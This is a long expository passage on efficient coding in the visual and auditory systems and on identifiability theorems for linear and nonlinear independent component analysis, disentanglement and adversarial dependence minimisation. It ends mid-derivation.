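Dan, Atick and Reid tested whitening over time in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They recorded from 51 cells in this nucleus, the relay in the thalamus between the retina and the visual cortex, while showing anaesthetised cats long stretches of up to ten movies, including *Casablanca*. In natural scenes, slow changes in brightness are much stronger than fast ones, with power falling roughly as 1/f², where f now stands for frequency in time. In the cells' responses, power was almost the same from 3 to 15 cycles per second, with an average deviation of 10.8%.

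The control stimulus was white noise, random flicker that is already uncorrelated. Responses to it had more power at higher frequencies, and the average deviation was 50.7%. The theory predicts this if the cells have a fixed filter whose gain rises with frequency. The result also shows that these cells do not produce a flat spectrum for every input.

The filtering was largely linear. Dan and colleagues measured each cell's receptive field with white noise and used it to predict the cell's response to short movies. Predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.48, slightly lower than the correlation between responses to two sets of repeats of the same movie.

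The responses were not white below 3 cycles per second, which Dan and colleagues attribute to the cells' short memory of less than a fifth of a second. They suggest that whitening above 15 cycles per second would amplify noise. The study included only X-cells, the roughly linear type for which Atick and Redlich had developed the theory. It analysed each cell's signal over time, so the result does not show whether different cells carry overlapping information.

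### Repeated messages in the optic nerve

The optic nerve is where redundancy should be most costly, since this is the stage of the visual pathway with the fewest neurons, as a commentary, *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes*, notes. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured how much information about natural movies pairs of salamander ganglion cells share. If cells A and B carry I(A) and I(B) bits about the movie separately and I(A, B) bits together, their fractional redundancy is

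[I(A) + I(B) − I(A, B)] / min{I(A), I(B)}

This measure of redundancy is 0 if the two cells carry independent information and 1 if one cell adds nothing to the other. If the cells carry 2 and 3 bits separately and 4.5 bits together, it is 0.25. The measure covers only shared information about the stimulus, so it is narrower than redundancy defined as a share of capacity. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it includes nonlinear dependence.

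Puchalla and colleagues recorded from 1,838 pairs of cells in four retinas. Redundancy reached about 50% in some neighbouring pairs. Most pairs were nearly independent, but small overlaps with many neighbours add up. They estimated that a typical cell shares more than 5% of its information with each of 114 others within half a millimetre, about a tenth of the cells in that area. By adding up these overlaps, they estimated that the population represents visual information about 11 times over. Counting only pairs with redundancy above 10% reduces the figure to 6. Both estimates extrapolate from pairs to the population, using an assumed density of cells.

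The retina's wiring seems to cause most of this redundancy. The estimate was still 10.8 when the movies were replaced with a flickering checkerboard, which has almost no correlations. Neighbouring cells receive signals from many of the same receptors, so they carry overlapping information even when the stimulus is nearly uncorrelated.

*Principles of perceptual representation* cites a finding that a decoder that ignores correlations between ganglion cells can extract more than 90% of their information about the stimulus. The cells can still be redundant. Suppose two cells signal the same brightness, each with its own random errors. A decoder loses nothing by treating the errors as independent, although the two cells carry largely the same information. Simoncelli calls this way of measuring redundancy controversial.

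### Receptive fields and thresholds

Although ganglion cells are redundant, they may still be less correlated than the image. Recordings from salamander retinas confirm this for artificial flicker with the same pairwise correlations as natural scenes. Correlations between ganglion cells extended about 400 micrometres across the retina, while those in the stimulus extended at least twice as far. With white noise, nearby cells were instead more correlated than the stimulus. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports correlations consistent with the result for flicker with natural correlations.

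The surrounds in the salamander recordings were weaker than whitening theory requires, and they accounted for only a small part of the decorrelation that the theory attributes to them. At a distance of 300 micrometres, the retina removed 92% of the correlation that remained after filtering by the receptive-field centres. The surrounds contributed about 25% of this reduction, nonlinear responses about 60%, and random variation in firing about 15%.

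The main nonlinearity is a high threshold. A ganglion cell is silent most of the time and fires in short bursts when its input is strong enough. Two cells with moderately correlated inputs will often cross their thresholds at different moments. Thresholds are especially effective at reducing negative correlations. If each of two cells is active 5.5% of the time, their correlation cannot be lower than −0.06, even if they are never active together.

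This decorrelation does not necessarily reduce dependence. In a model population with a fixed average firing rate, raising the threshold lowered the correlation between cells but made them more redundant. One likely reason is that at low thresholds the cells spread their few impulses thinly, so noise hides much of what they have in common. Random variation in firing also lowers correlation, but only by degrading the signal. Measuring correlation alone may therefore make a neural code look efficient when it is not.

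High thresholds help single cells use scarce impulses well. A typical salamander cell fires about once a second on average. To convey the most information at that rate, it would stay silent in 94.5% of 50-millisecond intervals and fire at 20 impulses per second in the rest. Real salamander cells reached a median of 73% of the best possible information rate, and macaque cells reached an estimated 81%. These results support Barlow's 1961 argument about scarce impulses, but the repetition that Puchalla and colleagues found counts against what he argued about dependence between fibres.

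Barlow's prediction that a relay should change its code with the statistics of its input has mixed support. In the salamander retina, receptive-field surrounds measured with naturalistic flicker were only slightly narrower than those measured with white noise, and they were no better at decorrelation. Other retinal recordings show faster responses and somewhat stronger surrounds when the stimulus is correlated in space and time. According to Simoncelli, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly adapts to the variance of its input in a way that appears to maximise the information it transmits.

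### What happens when the eyes move

Animals constantly shift their gaze, but few tests of decorrelation had included these movements. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, projected photographs onto isolated marmoset retinas, moving the images along gaze paths recorded from live marmosets. They compared the four most numerous types of primate ganglion cell: ON parasol, OFF parasol, ON midget and OFF midget. ON cells respond more strongly to light and OFF cells to darkness, and parasol cells are larger than midget cells.

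OFF midget cells were strongly decorrelated, but ON parasol cells were almost as correlated as the image itself. ON and OFF parasol cells were positively correlated with each other, although they respond best to opposite changes in brightness. In neighbouring ON parasol cells, more than 20% of a cell's information could be redundant. White noise produced little redundancy in any of the four cell types, so a test with white noise alone would have missed the redundancy in ON parasol cells.

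Correlations were highest when the gaze landed on edges or texture in the picture. A linear cell adds up the light across its receptive field, so small bright and dark patches cancel. A parasol cell instead combines many small subunits, each of which mostly passes on brightness changes in its preferred direction. Fine texture therefore excites the cell even if the average brightness stays the same, and a shift of gaze onto such texture excites many neighbouring cells together. Models with subunits reproduced how correlations depended on texture, but models with a linear receptive field followed by a threshold did not.

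Nonlinear responses reduced correlation in the salamander recordings but increased it here. The difference may come from both the kind of nonlinearity and the stimulus. A threshold acts on a cell's total signal, whereas subunits determine which patterns contribute to that signal. The flicker used in the salamander recordings also lacked the edges of real photographs and sudden shifts of gaze.

Karamanlis and colleagues consider it unlikely that the correlations protect against noise, which is how a defender of efficient coding might explain them. The most correlated cells were also the most reliable. They suggest that simultaneous firing marks an important feature, such as an edge, and distinguishes it from a change in brightness. They allow that the correlations might still be efficient for a larger population of several cell types. Mouse retinas gave similar results. Across eight cell types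 in the two species, those with more nonlinear receptive fields showed less decorrelation (rank correlation −0.76).

### From the optic nerve to the cortex

In humans, the two optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, while V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has about a billion neurons by Barlow's estimate, or about 500 for each fibre. Barlow took this expansion as a sign that redundancy increases on the way to the cortex.

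Simoncelli objects that a neuron in V1 need not have the same capacity as a fibre. Neurons in the cortex tend to fire less often, may use a different code, and can adapt in ways that carry information over longer periods. By Barlow's 1961 formula, a fibre that is active in a tenth of its intervals has a capacity of 0.47 bits per interval. If firing rate were the only factor, 500 neurons would have the same total capacity only if each were active in about 6 of every 100,000 intervals, which is six impulses in 17 minutes for intervals of 10 milliseconds. Lower firing rates alone are therefore unlikely to account for the difference, though a different code and adaptation could reduce it by an unknown amount.

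Simoncelli also argues that the hypothesis is only that sensory systems strive for independence, which biological constraints may prevent them from reaching. It is more realistic to expect each stage to have less dependence than the one before. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, since any remaining dependence can be attributed to a constraint.

In *Reduction of Information Redundancy in the Ascending Auditory Pathway*, Chechik and colleagues (2006) played natural sounds to cats and recorded from the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, the auditory thalamus and the auditory cortex. Cells in the midbrain were substantially more redundant than those in the thalamus or cortex, largely because midbrain cells tuned to similar pitches gave similar responses. Single cells in the thalamus and cortex also carried somewhat less information about which sound had been played.

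This is the clearest support for redundancy reduction along a pathway, but it comes from small groups of cells, so it does not show that the auditory cortex as a whole is less redundant than the midbrain. As in the salamander's retina, small overlaps can add up to a lot of redundancy across many cells.

Evidence from V1 is less clear. Simoncelli cites recordings in which natural stimuli outside a cell's usual receptive field made its responses more efficient. But he also cites recordings in which V1 cells responded nearly independently to stimuli close to white noise. The second finding fits the theory poorly, because a code adapted to natural images should normally be less efficient for other stimuli.

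### Oriented filters learned from photographs

Many neurons in V1, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. Whitening does not explain this preference, because it determines only how strongly the code should transmit each spatial frequency, and infinitely many sets of filters meet that condition. If the outputs of one set are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them, which means mixing them in a way that preserves all distances, leaves them uncorrelated with equal variance.

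Three methods that go beyond decorrelation produce oriented filters from natural images:

- Sparse coding describes each image patch as a sum of learned patterns and penalises the use of many patterns at once. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, obtained small, oriented patterns at several scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.
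- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*, found that most of these filters detect edges.
- Predictability minimisation trains features so that other networks cannot predict them from one another. Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin (1996), in *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors*, obtained orientation-sensitive edge detectors as well as detectors with an opposing centre and surround.

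None of these methods used recordings from the brain or labels for edges. Their success shows that natural image statistics and a suitable objective are enough to produce filters like those of simple cells. But since different objectives lead to similar filters, we cannot infer from this resemblance which objective the cortex optimises, if any. For example, the brain might have edge detectors because edges help it recognise objects.

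A matching receptive field also doesn't show how much redundancy the filter removes. For example, centre-surround receptive fields in the retina look like the theory's whitening filters, but in the salamander the surrounds accounted for only a quarter of the decorrelation.

### How little redundancy the orientation removes

In *Factorial Coding of Natural Images*, Bethge (2006) measured the benefit of oriented filters by comparing how much different linear transformations reduce total correlation in image patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. Some of these transformations only decorrelate, including principal component analysis, whose filters spread over the whole patch, and a randomly chosen set of whitening filters. All the decorrelating transformations performed within about 5% of one another. The additional gain from ICA was always below 2%, although its filters look far more like the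 receptive fields of simple cells.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) checked this result in *Natural Image Coding in V1* because some earlier studies had reported much larger gains. They compared total correlation, how well each method's statistical model fits the images, and how accurately each code can reproduce an image with a given number of bits. ICA had only a small advantage on every measure. So if simple cells are roughly linear filters, redundancy reduction is a weak explanation for their preferred orientations.

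Decorrelation does not necessarily make the components of natural images nearly independent. Eichhorn and colleagues also tried a model whose probability depends only on the distance from the centre of the whitened data, so it favours no direction. With just two parameters, it fitted the images better than the ICA model. A lot of dependence can remain in such a distribution, but no rotation can remove it, because every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged.

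For example, let g₁ and g₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance, and let two filters give the outputs c·g₁ and c·g₂. The shared factor c is the local contrast of the image, which varies. The outputs are uncorrelated and also mean-independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the expected value of the other. But they are not independent, because a large output from one filter suggests that the contrast is high, which makes a large output from the other, whether positive or negative, more likely.

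Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Signal Statistics and Sensory Gain Control*, found this pattern in the outputs of oriented filters applied to natural images, and in filtered natural sounds. Since the filters share a changing scale, the remedy is to divide by an estimate of it. In divisive normalisation, the squared output Lᵢ² of each filter becomes

Rᵢ = Lᵢ² / (σ² + Σ wⱼᵢLⱼ²)

The sum runs over neighbouring filters, and the constant σ² keeps the denominator above zero. When many neighbours respond strongly, the denominator grows and reduces the filter's normalised response. Schwartz and Simoncelli chose σ² and the weights wⱼᵢ to make the normalised responses to natural signals as independent as possible.

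Physiologists already knew that a pattern around a V1 cell's receptive field can suppress the cell's response, and that one tone can suppress an auditory nerve fibre's response to another. The normalisation model reproduced both effects with weights derived from natural images and sounds rather than from the recordings. This is stronger evidence for redundancy reduction than a learned filter that resembles a receptive field, because normalisation removes dependence that linear filters leave behind. But the recordings are of single cells responding to artificial patterns and tones, so they do not show how independent the cells are of one another under natural stimuli.

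## Theorems on when independent components are the true sources

Nobody can check whether the edge filters that ICA learns from photographs are correct, because nobody knows the true components of a photograph. Other problems have a definite answer, such as separating the voices of two people who talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of both voices. If the voices are independent, an engineer can look for a transformation of the recordings that has independent outputs. Identifiability is the question of whether these outputs must be the original voices. They almost always must be if the mixture is linear, but independence alone does not guarantee it if the mixture is nonlinear. This affects every method that trains a neural network to make its features independent.

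### Mixing and whitening

Linear ICA assumes that the observations x are a linear mixture of independent sources s:

x = As

Both the mixing matrix A and the sources are unknown. In the standard case there are as many observations as sources, A is invertible and there is no noise. Even then, the observations x don't determine the order or scale of the sources. Reordering the sources along with their columns of A leaves x unchanged, and so does doubling a source and halving its column. By convention, each source therefore has mean 0 and variance 1.

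The covariance matrix of x is then AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies x by a matrix V chosen so that the result has uncorrelated components with variance 1. The combined matrix VA is orthogonal, so the whitened data are the sources after a rotation and possibly a reflection. Covariances cannot determine the rotation, because they give only n(n + 1)/2 equations for the n² entries of A. For ten sources, there are 55 equations for 100 unknowns, and the rotation's 45 angles remain undetermined.

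### Two sources

Let s₁ and s₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂. The observations have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances 18 and 2, so dividing by the standard deviations whitens the data:

w₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√18 = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

w₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

These outputs are still dependent because in every case exactly one of them is zero, w₂ when the sources agree and w₁ when they differ. A further rotation by 45° recovers the sources.

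To see that no other rotation would do, let y₁ and y₂ be the sources rotated by an angle θ. Since s₁² and s₂² are always 1,

y₁² = 1 + s₁s₂ sin 2θ and y₂² = 1 − s₁s₂ sin 2θ

The average of y₁²y₂² is therefore 1 − sin² 2θ. If y₁ and y₂ were independent, it would equal the product of the averages of y₁² and y₂², which is 1. The average is 1 only when θ is a multiple of 90°, and such a rotation just swaps the sources or changes their signs.

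The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian sources is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves this density unchanged, so the outputs are independent at every angle and no statistic can distinguish the original sources from rotated versions of them.

| Mutual information between the two signals | Sources of 1 or −1 | Gaussian sources |
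|---|---|---|
| observations | 2 bits | 0.74 bits |
| after whitening | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| after the correct rotation | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain intuitively why this works for non-Gaussian sources in general. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An algorithm can therefore look for the directions in which the whitened data are least Gaussian.

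### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that the sources are identifiable when

- x = As with an invertible matrix A,
- the sources are mutually independent and none is constant, and
- at most one source is Gaussian.

Any invertible linear transformation of x with independent outputs then recovers the sources, except for their order, scale and sign.

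For two sources with smooth densities there is a short proof, along the lines of one by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the source densities. If the outputs are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one function of y₁ and one of y₂, so its cross-derivative is zero. For sources rotated by θ, the cross-derivative is

½ sin 2θ [ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)]

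Unless θ is a multiple of 90°, the bracket must be zero for every pair of source values. Both second derivatives must then equal the same constant, and only Gaussian densities have a logarithm with a constant second derivative.

Comon used the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s, as *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* recounts. Under this theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable they share is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one output. If only one source is Gaussian, it cannot appear in two outputs either, because they would share no other source and would be correlated. Since this argument compares outputs two at a time, pairwise independence is enough. An invertible linear mixture of such sources therefore cannot produce three variables that are pairwise but not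 mutually independent.

Later results adjust the conditions. With several Gaussian sources, ICA can still separate all the non-Gaussian ones. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the limit of one Gaussian source applies only when the sources do not outnumber the observations, and they derive the exact condition for when they do. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that sources remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix. This requires that the columns of A are linearly independent and that no source is the sum of another random variable and independent Gaussian noise.

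*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that sources are identifiable even if they are only pairwise mean-independent, provided that their distributions are sufficiently general. This condition excludes the earlier example of two Gaussian filter outputs that share a varying contrast, because no rotation changes their joint distribution.

Comon's theorem assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. Photographs don't fit this assumption, because the outputs of ICA on natural images still depend on one another through local contrast. The theorem therefore doesn't show that edge filters are the true components of photographs.

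### Infomax

Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, arrived at ICA by maximising the information that a network transmits. Their method is known as infomax. The network computes u = Wx and passes each uᵢ through an increasing S-shaped function g, which gives an output yᵢ between 0 and 1. The information that the output carries about the input is

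I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y | x) is the uncertainty about the output that remains when the input is known. It comes entirely from noise. If the noise is very small and does not depend on W, maximising information means maximising the joint entropy H(y), which splits into

H(y) = Σ H(yᵢ) − total correlation of y

For continuous variables, H is the differential entropy, which can be negative. Between 0 and 1 its highest value is 0, for a uniform distribution. Since g acts on each output separately and is invertible, y has the same total correlation as u. The entropy of a single output is −D(pᵢ ‖ g′), where pᵢ is the density of uᵢ, g′ is the slope of g, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two densities are equal. Substituting gives

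H(y) = −(total correlation of u) − Σ D(pᵢ ‖ g′)

Maximising joint entropy therefore minimises the sum of total correlation and mismatch. If g is the cumulative distribution function of the sources, then recovering the sources makes both terms zero. No other W can do better, and by Comon's theorem any W that does equally well also recovers the sources.

If g is the logistic function, the learning rule changes W in proportion to

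(I − E[tanh(u/2) uᵀ]) W

where I is the identity matrix and E stands for the average over the data. Forré shows that multiplying the ordinary gradient by WᵀW to reach this form amounts to using a different measure of distance between matrices. Learning stops when tanh(uᵢ/2) is uncorrelated with uⱼ for every pair of different outputs. The rule thus goes beyond whitening by removing a nonlinear correlation. Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, started from the other goal and derived a learning rule that minimises the dependence among the outputs.

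The two goals coincide only under these conditions, and choosing the wrong g breaks them. The slope of the logistic function is a density with a higher peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, which suits signals such as speech but not sources that are always close to 1 or −1. If such sources are blurred very slightly so that they have densities, their total correlation is zero when W separates them. But the joint entropy is about 0.13 bits higher for the whitened mixture w₁ and w₂, whose total correlation is about 1 bit. w₁ and w₂ are each often close to zero, where the logistic density peaks, and this better match raises the joint entropy by more than their dependence lowers it, so infomax would choose the mixture over the true sources.

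Noise can also make maximising information conflict with minimising dependence. Suppose a Gaussian signal of variance 1 can travel through two outputs, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Sending the signal through one output delivers 0.5 bits. Sending a copy through the other raises this to 0.79 bits but makes the outputs dependent. In Barlow's noiseless model of two nerve fibres, all 24 reversible codes transmit the same information but differ in total correlation, so maximising information does not favour the codes with less dependence.

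### Independent outputs from any nonlinear mixture

A neural network can compute much more than linear functions, so the natural extension of the model is

x = f(s)

where f is an unknown smooth, invertible function. Darmois had shown by 1952 that independence does not identify the sources of such a mixture. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results*, generalised his construction. For two observed variables it consists of two steps.

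1. Keep x₁ as the first output.
2. Replace x₂ with its conditional distribution function, z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). This is the share of cases with the same x₁ in which the second variable is no greater than x₂.

z₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the outputs are independent. The construction doesn't use the sources. It also works after any invertible transformation of the data, so almost any function of the data can serve as an "independent component". With more variables, the same procedure replaces x₃ with its distribution function given x₁ and x₂, and so on.

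Consider two independent waiting times, s₁ and s₂, each with the exponential density e⁻ˢ. Suppose we observe their total, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the first waiting time, x₂ = s₁. The joint density of s₁ and s₂ is e^(−(s₁ + s₂)), which depends only on the total, so every way of dividing a given total is equally likely. Darmois's second output is therefore s₁/(s₁ + s₂), the first waiting time's share of the total. The total and the share are independent, even though each depends on both waiting times.

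The outputs can even have the same distributions as the true sources. If T is the sum of the two waiting times, T − ln(1 + T) and −ln(s₁/T) are independent, and both have the density e⁻ˢ. For waiting times of 1 and 3, these outputs are about 2.39 and 1.39. Non-Gaussianity cannot distinguish the true sources from the false ones here, because both are equally non-Gaussian.

More data would not help either. Even an infinite sample gives only the exact distribution of x, and the true and false waiting times are both functions of x with the same joint distribution. Increasing the weight λ of a dependence penalty would not help, because the penalty is already zero for both. A term that rewards keeping information would not distinguish them, since both encoders are invertible. A preference for linear functions would select the true waiting times in this example, but only because the mixture happened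 to be linear.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen also described a construction that changes the sources in only one region. It starts with two independent uniform sources, which together fill a square evenly. It then rotates each point of a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that varies with the distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. The rotation preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly and the new coordinates are still independent. Such rotations can be arbitrarily weak or strong, and several can be combined.

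### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Disentanglement research has the same problem. It usually uses a variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the input. Training also pushes the features towards a chosen distribution, called the prior. The prior is usually a set of independent Gaussians, so the rotation problem of linear ICA also applies.

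Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem about any two or more independent factors z with a joint density. There are infinitely many invertible functions h for which h(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of h(z) changes with every factor almost everywhere. The proof constructs them as follows:

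1. Apply each factor's cumulative distribution function, which makes the factors uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert the uniform values into standard Gaussian ones.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each is a mixture of all the factors.
4. Reverse the second and first steps to restore the original distributions.

For example, if two uniform factors have the values 0.2 and 0.9, the corresponding Gaussian values are −0.84 and 1.28. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are 0.31 and −1.50, which convert back to uniform values of 0.62 and 0.07. If only the first factor changes, from 0.2 to 0.3, both of these values change, to 0.70 and 0.10.

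Suppose a decoder turns z into images. A second decoder that first undoes h and then applies the original decoder produces the same distribution of images from h(z). Images alone therefore cannot determine which model is true. If a representation learned from them is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to h(z).

The theorem thus shows that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to disentangle the factors for every generative model with independent factors, though one could still succeed on a particular dataset. Locatello and colleagues conclude that such success requires inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that match how the data arose. The theorem does not cover methods that use labels or the order of video frames. It also does not cover dependent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

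A more elaborate prior does not avoid the problem if the features remain independent and the decoder is unrestricted. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026), for example, gives each feature its own adaptive mixture of Gaussians as a prior. This can fit non-Gaussian factors more closely, but the theorem covers every independent prior with a density, so the prior alone cannot make the factors identifiable.

### Time and auxiliary variables

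Observing how the sources change can restore identifiability. In the waiting-time example, suppose the second waiting time has density 2e⁻²ˢ on some days, making it half as long on average. The true waiting times are independent on both kinds of day, but the total and the first waiting time's share of it are independent only on the original days. On the new days, that share averages 58% when the total is 1 and 77% when it is 4. Requiring independence on each kind of day therefore excludes this false solution.

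Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general theorem. They assume an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the time, a class label or the previous observation, given which the sources are independent:

log p(s | u) = Σ qᵢ(sᵢ, u)

A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. It classifies each pair using a sum of terms ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), each using only one feature hᵢ(x). If the assumptions hold, the features match the true sources, except for their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

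The most demanding assumption is that u changes the source distributions in sufficiently varied ways. For n sources, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the first and second derivatives of the log densities are linearly independent. Some simple families of distributions, including Gaussian time series with ordinary autocorrelation, never satisfy this condition. For these, a second theorem shows that the network recovers a linear mixture of functions of the sources, which linear ICA may then separate. The second theorem also covers the waiting times and requires at least three kinds of day for them.

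Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti sketch why a changing distribution helps so much. If a recording is divided into segments with different source distributions but the same mixing function, the log density of x in every segment contains the same term for how f stretches or compresses space. Subtracting one segment's log density from another's removes this term and leaves linear equations between functions of the true sources and functions of any rival solution. With enough segments, the nonlinear problem becomes a linear one. In the simplest models, the result determines only the squares of the sources, not their signs.

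Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to variational autoencoders in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, using a prior that depends on the auxiliary variable. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, the paper's identifiability results were the strongest so far among those based on changing distributions. The results also allow for noise in the observations. The sources must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and exponential distributions, and the segments must be known.

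Dependence over time can help identify the sources even when the distributions stay constant. If the sources are independent, the present value of one is also independent of past values of the others, which adds a constraint for every time lag. An early proof by Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) required each source to have a different autocorrelation function. Hyvärinen and Morioka removed that requirement in 2017 for sources with sufficiently strong non-Gaussian dependence over time.

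These theorems do not contradict the one by Locatello and colleagues, because they use more than the distribution of single observations. But Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that an auxiliary variable u computed from x itself can violate the assumption that the sources are independent given u. A researcher who uses class labels must also assume that the factors are independent within each class, and the labels alone provide no evidence of that.

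### Restricting the mixing function

The alternative is to allow fewer functions f. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studied three classes between linear and unrestricted functions.

| Mixing function | Local property | Are the sources identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| conformal | preserves all angles | yes, under mild conditions on the sources |
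| orthogonal | keeps the coordinate directions at right angles | locally; the general question is open |
| volume-preserving | preserves volumes | no |

For conformal functions the result resembles Comon's, again with at most one Gaussian source. But this class of functions is narrow in three or more dimensions, where Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that the only conformal functions from a space to itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions in a sphere. The class is larger when there are more observed values than sources, as in images.

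Orthogonal functions are far more varied, so the result for them is weaker. Suppose we know the mixing function at first, and later know it only for source values near the edge of their range. Any smooth, gradual change to the function in the interior will then be detectable from the data, as long as the function remains orthogonal. The theorem does not rule out a different solution that cannot be reached by gradual change. In some cases, the data definitely do not determine the true sources. For example, polar coordinates form an orthogonal function that can turn independent sources into a rotationally symmetric cloud, and inverting the function after any rotation of that cloud gives new independent sources.

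Preserving volume is too weak a condition to identify the sources because it places only one constraint on the derivatives of f at each point, whereas being conformal places 54 in ten dimensions. Swirls, for example, preserve volume. Buchholz and colleagues prove that other solutions exist under this condition even when the distribution of the sources is known, as long as its density is sufficiently smooth.

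Other theorems restrict which sources affect which observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) shows identifiability without an auxiliary variable if the mixing is sparse, so that each source influences only some of the observations in a suitable pattern. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to nonlinear mixtures. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) uses ICA results for data from several environments to study causal graphs.

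*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) restricts both the function and the sources. The function must be real analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, and the sources must have distributions like the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp kink at its peak. A smooth, invertible change of variables can move a kink but cannot create or remove one, so the kinks of a rival solution must line up with those of the true sources. The kinks form lines, which swirls near the peak would generally bend.

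### From infinite data to a real training run

These theorems concern exact distributions, but a researcher has only a finite sample. In the two-source example, the average of y₁²y₂² indicated the correct rotation. Suppose instead that the sources are almost Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.1. (Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, and is zero for a Gaussian.) The average then differs from 1 by at most 0.05. With 1,000 observations, its standard error is about 0.09, so chance can easily hide this difference. With 100,000, the standard error is about 0.009. Comon's theorem applies equally to these sources and to the sources of 1 and −1, but the almost Gaussian sources require far more data.

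How much data nonlinear ICA requires is a newer question. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies it for the contrastive approach of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner. Their own theorem assumes infinite data, a network that can approximate any function, and training that reaches the best possible solution. Real training can stop at a poor solution even when the best one is unique. The theorem also requires the learned features to be an invertible function of the data, which they did not enforce in their simulations.

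Real mixing functions may be only nearly conformal or nearly sparse, and real factors only nearly independent. An identifiability theorem does not by itself guarantee that a small violation of its assumptions leads to a small error in the recovered sources. Buchholz and colleagues note that this guarantee would require additional stability results, which they leave to future work.

Dependent outputs from a well-trained encoder can be evidence against a model, as they were for linear mixtures and photographs, but independent outputs are much weaker evidence for it, because Darmois's construction produces them from any data. To test whether a nonlinear method has recovered the true sources, researchers therefore need data whose sources they already know.

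## Adversarial training against dependence: the methods and their guarantees

Training a neural network towards independent features requires a measure of dependence that gradient descent can reduce. Total correlation is too hard to compute for hundreds of features, and covariances miss nonlinear dependence.

Adversarial methods use a second network, the adversary, to search for dependence. The two networks play a minimax game in which the adversary learns to maximise the dependence it finds and the encoder learns to minimise it. In predictability minimisation, the adversary predicts each feature from the rest. In the discriminator game, it distinguishes real feature vectors from shuffled ones. In Adversarial Dependence Minimization (ADM), it transforms each feature before predicting it. The guarantees for all three assume networks that can compute any function, unlimited data, and training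 that finds the best solution.

### Predicting each unit from the others

The encoder in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* has n output units with values between 0 and 1. Each unit yᵢ has its own predictor, a network that receives the other n − 1 units and returns a guess Pᵢ. The predictors minimise the squared error of their guesses, so an ideal predictor returns the mean of yᵢ given the other units. In the version that Schmidhuber preferred, the encoder maximises the same error, summed over all units and inputs:

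V_C = ½ Σ (yᵢ − Pᵢ)²

Let ȳᵢ be the average of yᵢ over all inputs. With ideal predictors, the error splits into two parts:

V_C = ½ Σ (yᵢ − ȳᵢ)² − ½ Σ (Pᵢ − ȳᵢ)²

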